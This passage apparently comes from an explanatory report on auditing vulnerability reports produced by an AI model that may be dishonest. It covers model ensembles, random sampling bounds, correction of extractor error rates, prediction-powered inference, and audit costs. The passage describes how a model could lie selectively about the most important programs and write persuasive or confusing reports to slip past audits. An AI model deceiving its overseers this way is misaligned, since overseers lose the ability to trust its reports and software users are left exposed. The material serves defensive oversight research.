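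Voting still helped, since a single version failed on an average of 387 cases and a majority vote of three failed on 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that voting in groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The figure fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs in a group.

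The evidence is mixed on whether different models find the same flaws. In *QuiLL* (2025), models found largely the same software vulnerabilities, and all of them missed some. But *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that each model caught some vulnerabilities that others missed. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models investigated records of computer attacks and seldom raised the same false alarm. Missed attacks were harder to compare, although missed flaws matter most to an overseer who wants to release software.

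These studies all measured honest mistakes. Dishonest models with similar goals could choose to tell the same lie, and their errors might then be perfectly correlated. A second model is worth consulting to catch careless errors, but agreement among several models can't establish that software is safe.

### Checking a random sample

A random audit works even if every error has the same cause, because the randomness comes from how the overseer picks the sample. Suppose the overseer draws 300 reports at random after the corpus is fixed, and engineers find that all 300 are correct. If 1% of the reports were false, the chance of drawing no false ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The overseer can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the reports are false.

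In general, after n checks without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. This limit hardly depends on the size of the corpus, so 300 checks would give about the same limit for ten million reports as for 10,000. If the engineers find three false reports among the 300, the limit rises from about 1% to about 2.6%.

A rate measured on a sample applies to the rest only if the sample is random. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they had reviewed on Anthropic's dashboard, but if they started with the most convincing reports, the unreviewed ones could be much less accurate.

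What the audit establishes also depends on what the engineers compare the extractor's answers with. If they read each report and compare the answers with it, they find the extractor's mistakes but not the author's lies. If they compare the answers with their own tests of the software, they can find both without reading any reports.

### Correcting the extractor's mistakes

The extractor's mistakes don't simply cancel out. Suppose it answers "yes" for 90% of the reports that describe a serious flaw (its sensitivity) and "no" for 95% of those that don't (its specificity). If θ is the true share of reports that describe a serious flaw, the share p of "yes" answers will be, on average,

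p = 0.90θ + 0.05(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives a standard correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

θ = (p + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose an extractor answers "yes" for 90% of the reports that describe a serious flaw and for 5% of those that don't. If 12% of its answers are "yes", the true share of reports describing a serious flaw is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 8.2%. Out of 10,000 reports, about 824 describe a serious flaw, and the extractor answers "yes" for about 741 of them. It also wrongly answers "yes" for about 459 of the other 9,176, so more than a third of its 1,200 "yes" answers are wrong.

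The two error rates have to be estimated from a sample that people have checked, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this uncertainty. If people check 150 reports that describe a serious flaw and 150 that don't, the 8.2% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Most of that margin comes from uncertainty about the specificity, because most reports don't describe a serious flaw. Checking 50 that do and 250 that don't would reduce the margin to about three points for the same amount of work.

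The correction fails when the observed share is very low. An extractor with 95% specificity should answer "yes" for at least 5% of the reports even if none describes a serious flaw, so if the observed share is 3%, the formula gives a negative number. The problem is worse when the extractor never answers "yes". In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23, and the correction couldn't recover any of them.

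Correcting for the extractor's errors can also fail if its error rates vary between authors. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested AI judges on biology answers by two models. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.53 on one model's answers but only 0.18 on the other's, where zero would mean its verdicts carried no information. Using one model's error rates to correct the results for both produced a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. An overseer who measured the extractor's error rates on honest reports could make the same mistake with hostile ones, which may be written to confuse it. The checked sample should therefore come from the hostile corpus.

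Even a perfect correction gives only the share of reports that describe a serious flaw. The overseer needs test results to estimate the share of software that has such a flaw.

### Combining the reports with tests

Prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many cheap predictions with a small number of reliable measurements. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) uses it to correct the mistakes of a program that extracts values from models' answers, which is very close to the overseer's problem. The estimate is

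(average prediction for the whole corpus) − (average of prediction minus truth in the checked sample).

Suppose the extractor's answers imply that 3% of programs are flawed. Engineers test 300 programs chosen at random and find serious flaws in 60, or 20%. The extractor had answered "yes" for nine of the 300, or 3%, so it underestimated the share in the sample by 17 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 3% + 17% = 20%.

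Because the sample is random, its average error differs from that of the whole corpus only by chance. If the tests are accurate, the estimate is therefore right on average even if the model lied in every report, and lies affect only its precision. The table below shows the margin of error at 95% confidence when 20% of the software has a serious flaw and engineers test 300 programs.

| What the estimate uses | Margin of error, in percentage points |
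|---|---|
| Tests alone | 4.5 |
| Tests and reports that are wrong about 2% of the programs, equally often in each direction | 1.8 |
| Tests and reports that make the true 20% look like 3% | 4.3 |
| Tests and reports that say the opposite of the truth about every program | 9.1 |

Mostly honest reports are very useful, since matching their precision with tests alone would take about 1,900 tests. Reports that hide most of the flaws add almost nothing to the tests, and reports that are always wrong make the estimate worse. A later version of the method, which Fiedler calls PPI++, reduces the harm from wrong reports by giving reports less weight when they don't match the tests. If their weight falls to zero, the estimate uses the tests alone.

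*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) shows how much such corrections matter when researchers use a language model to label text and then look for relationships between the labels and other data. Without correction, the methods in this study found nonexistent relationships 30% to 38% of the time, compared with an intended rate of 5%. One correction method restored the intended rate with as few as 100 human labels. With 1,000 human labels, though, using those labels alone gave the best balance between false findings and missed ones.

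### What an audit costs and misses

An audit takes a long time because somebody has to do the work that the statistics were meant to avoid. Stenberg estimated that checking a vulnerability report takes hours to days. Testing 300 programs at one day each would take one engineer more than a year. Reading 300 reports would be much quicker, but it would expose the readers to the model's arguments and wouldn't reveal a well-written lie.

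If people have to read reports, someone else should make the decision. Each reader can see a few reports and return only a "yes" or "no" for each, as an extractor would. A persuasive report may still change its reader's answer, but the overseer never sees the argument.

A trusted AI could replace some of the human work, but its help is limited if it is no more capable than the model it evaluates. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that, with such a judge, measuring the model's accuracy still takes at least half as many verified answers as it would without one, whichever correction method is used.

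The tests may also be wrong. If the engineers miss the same well-hidden flaws that the reports leave out, they will count those reports as correct. A clean sample of 300 then means only that the engineers found nothing that contradicted the reports.

Even with perfect tests, a random audit will probably miss rare lies. An error rate just under 1% would mean almost 100 false reports in the corpus. If the model lies in only ten reports, 300 random checks have a 26% chance of catching at least one. For a 95% chance, the engineers would have to check about 2,600 reports, or 9,500 if there is only one lie.

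If the model can choose where to lie, an accurate estimate of the overall percentage may still give the overseer no reason to trust any particular program. Ten false reports would change the percentage by at most a tenth of a point, but they could cover the ten programs that an attacker would most like to break into.

The overseer can reduce this risk by testing all of the most important programs and a random sample of the others. The ranking of importance has to come from a source that the model doesn't control, such as records of how many organisations use each program. If engineers test all of the 50 most widely used programs, the model gains nothing by lying about those, even if it knows which they are, because the overseer can rely on the test results instead of the model's reports.
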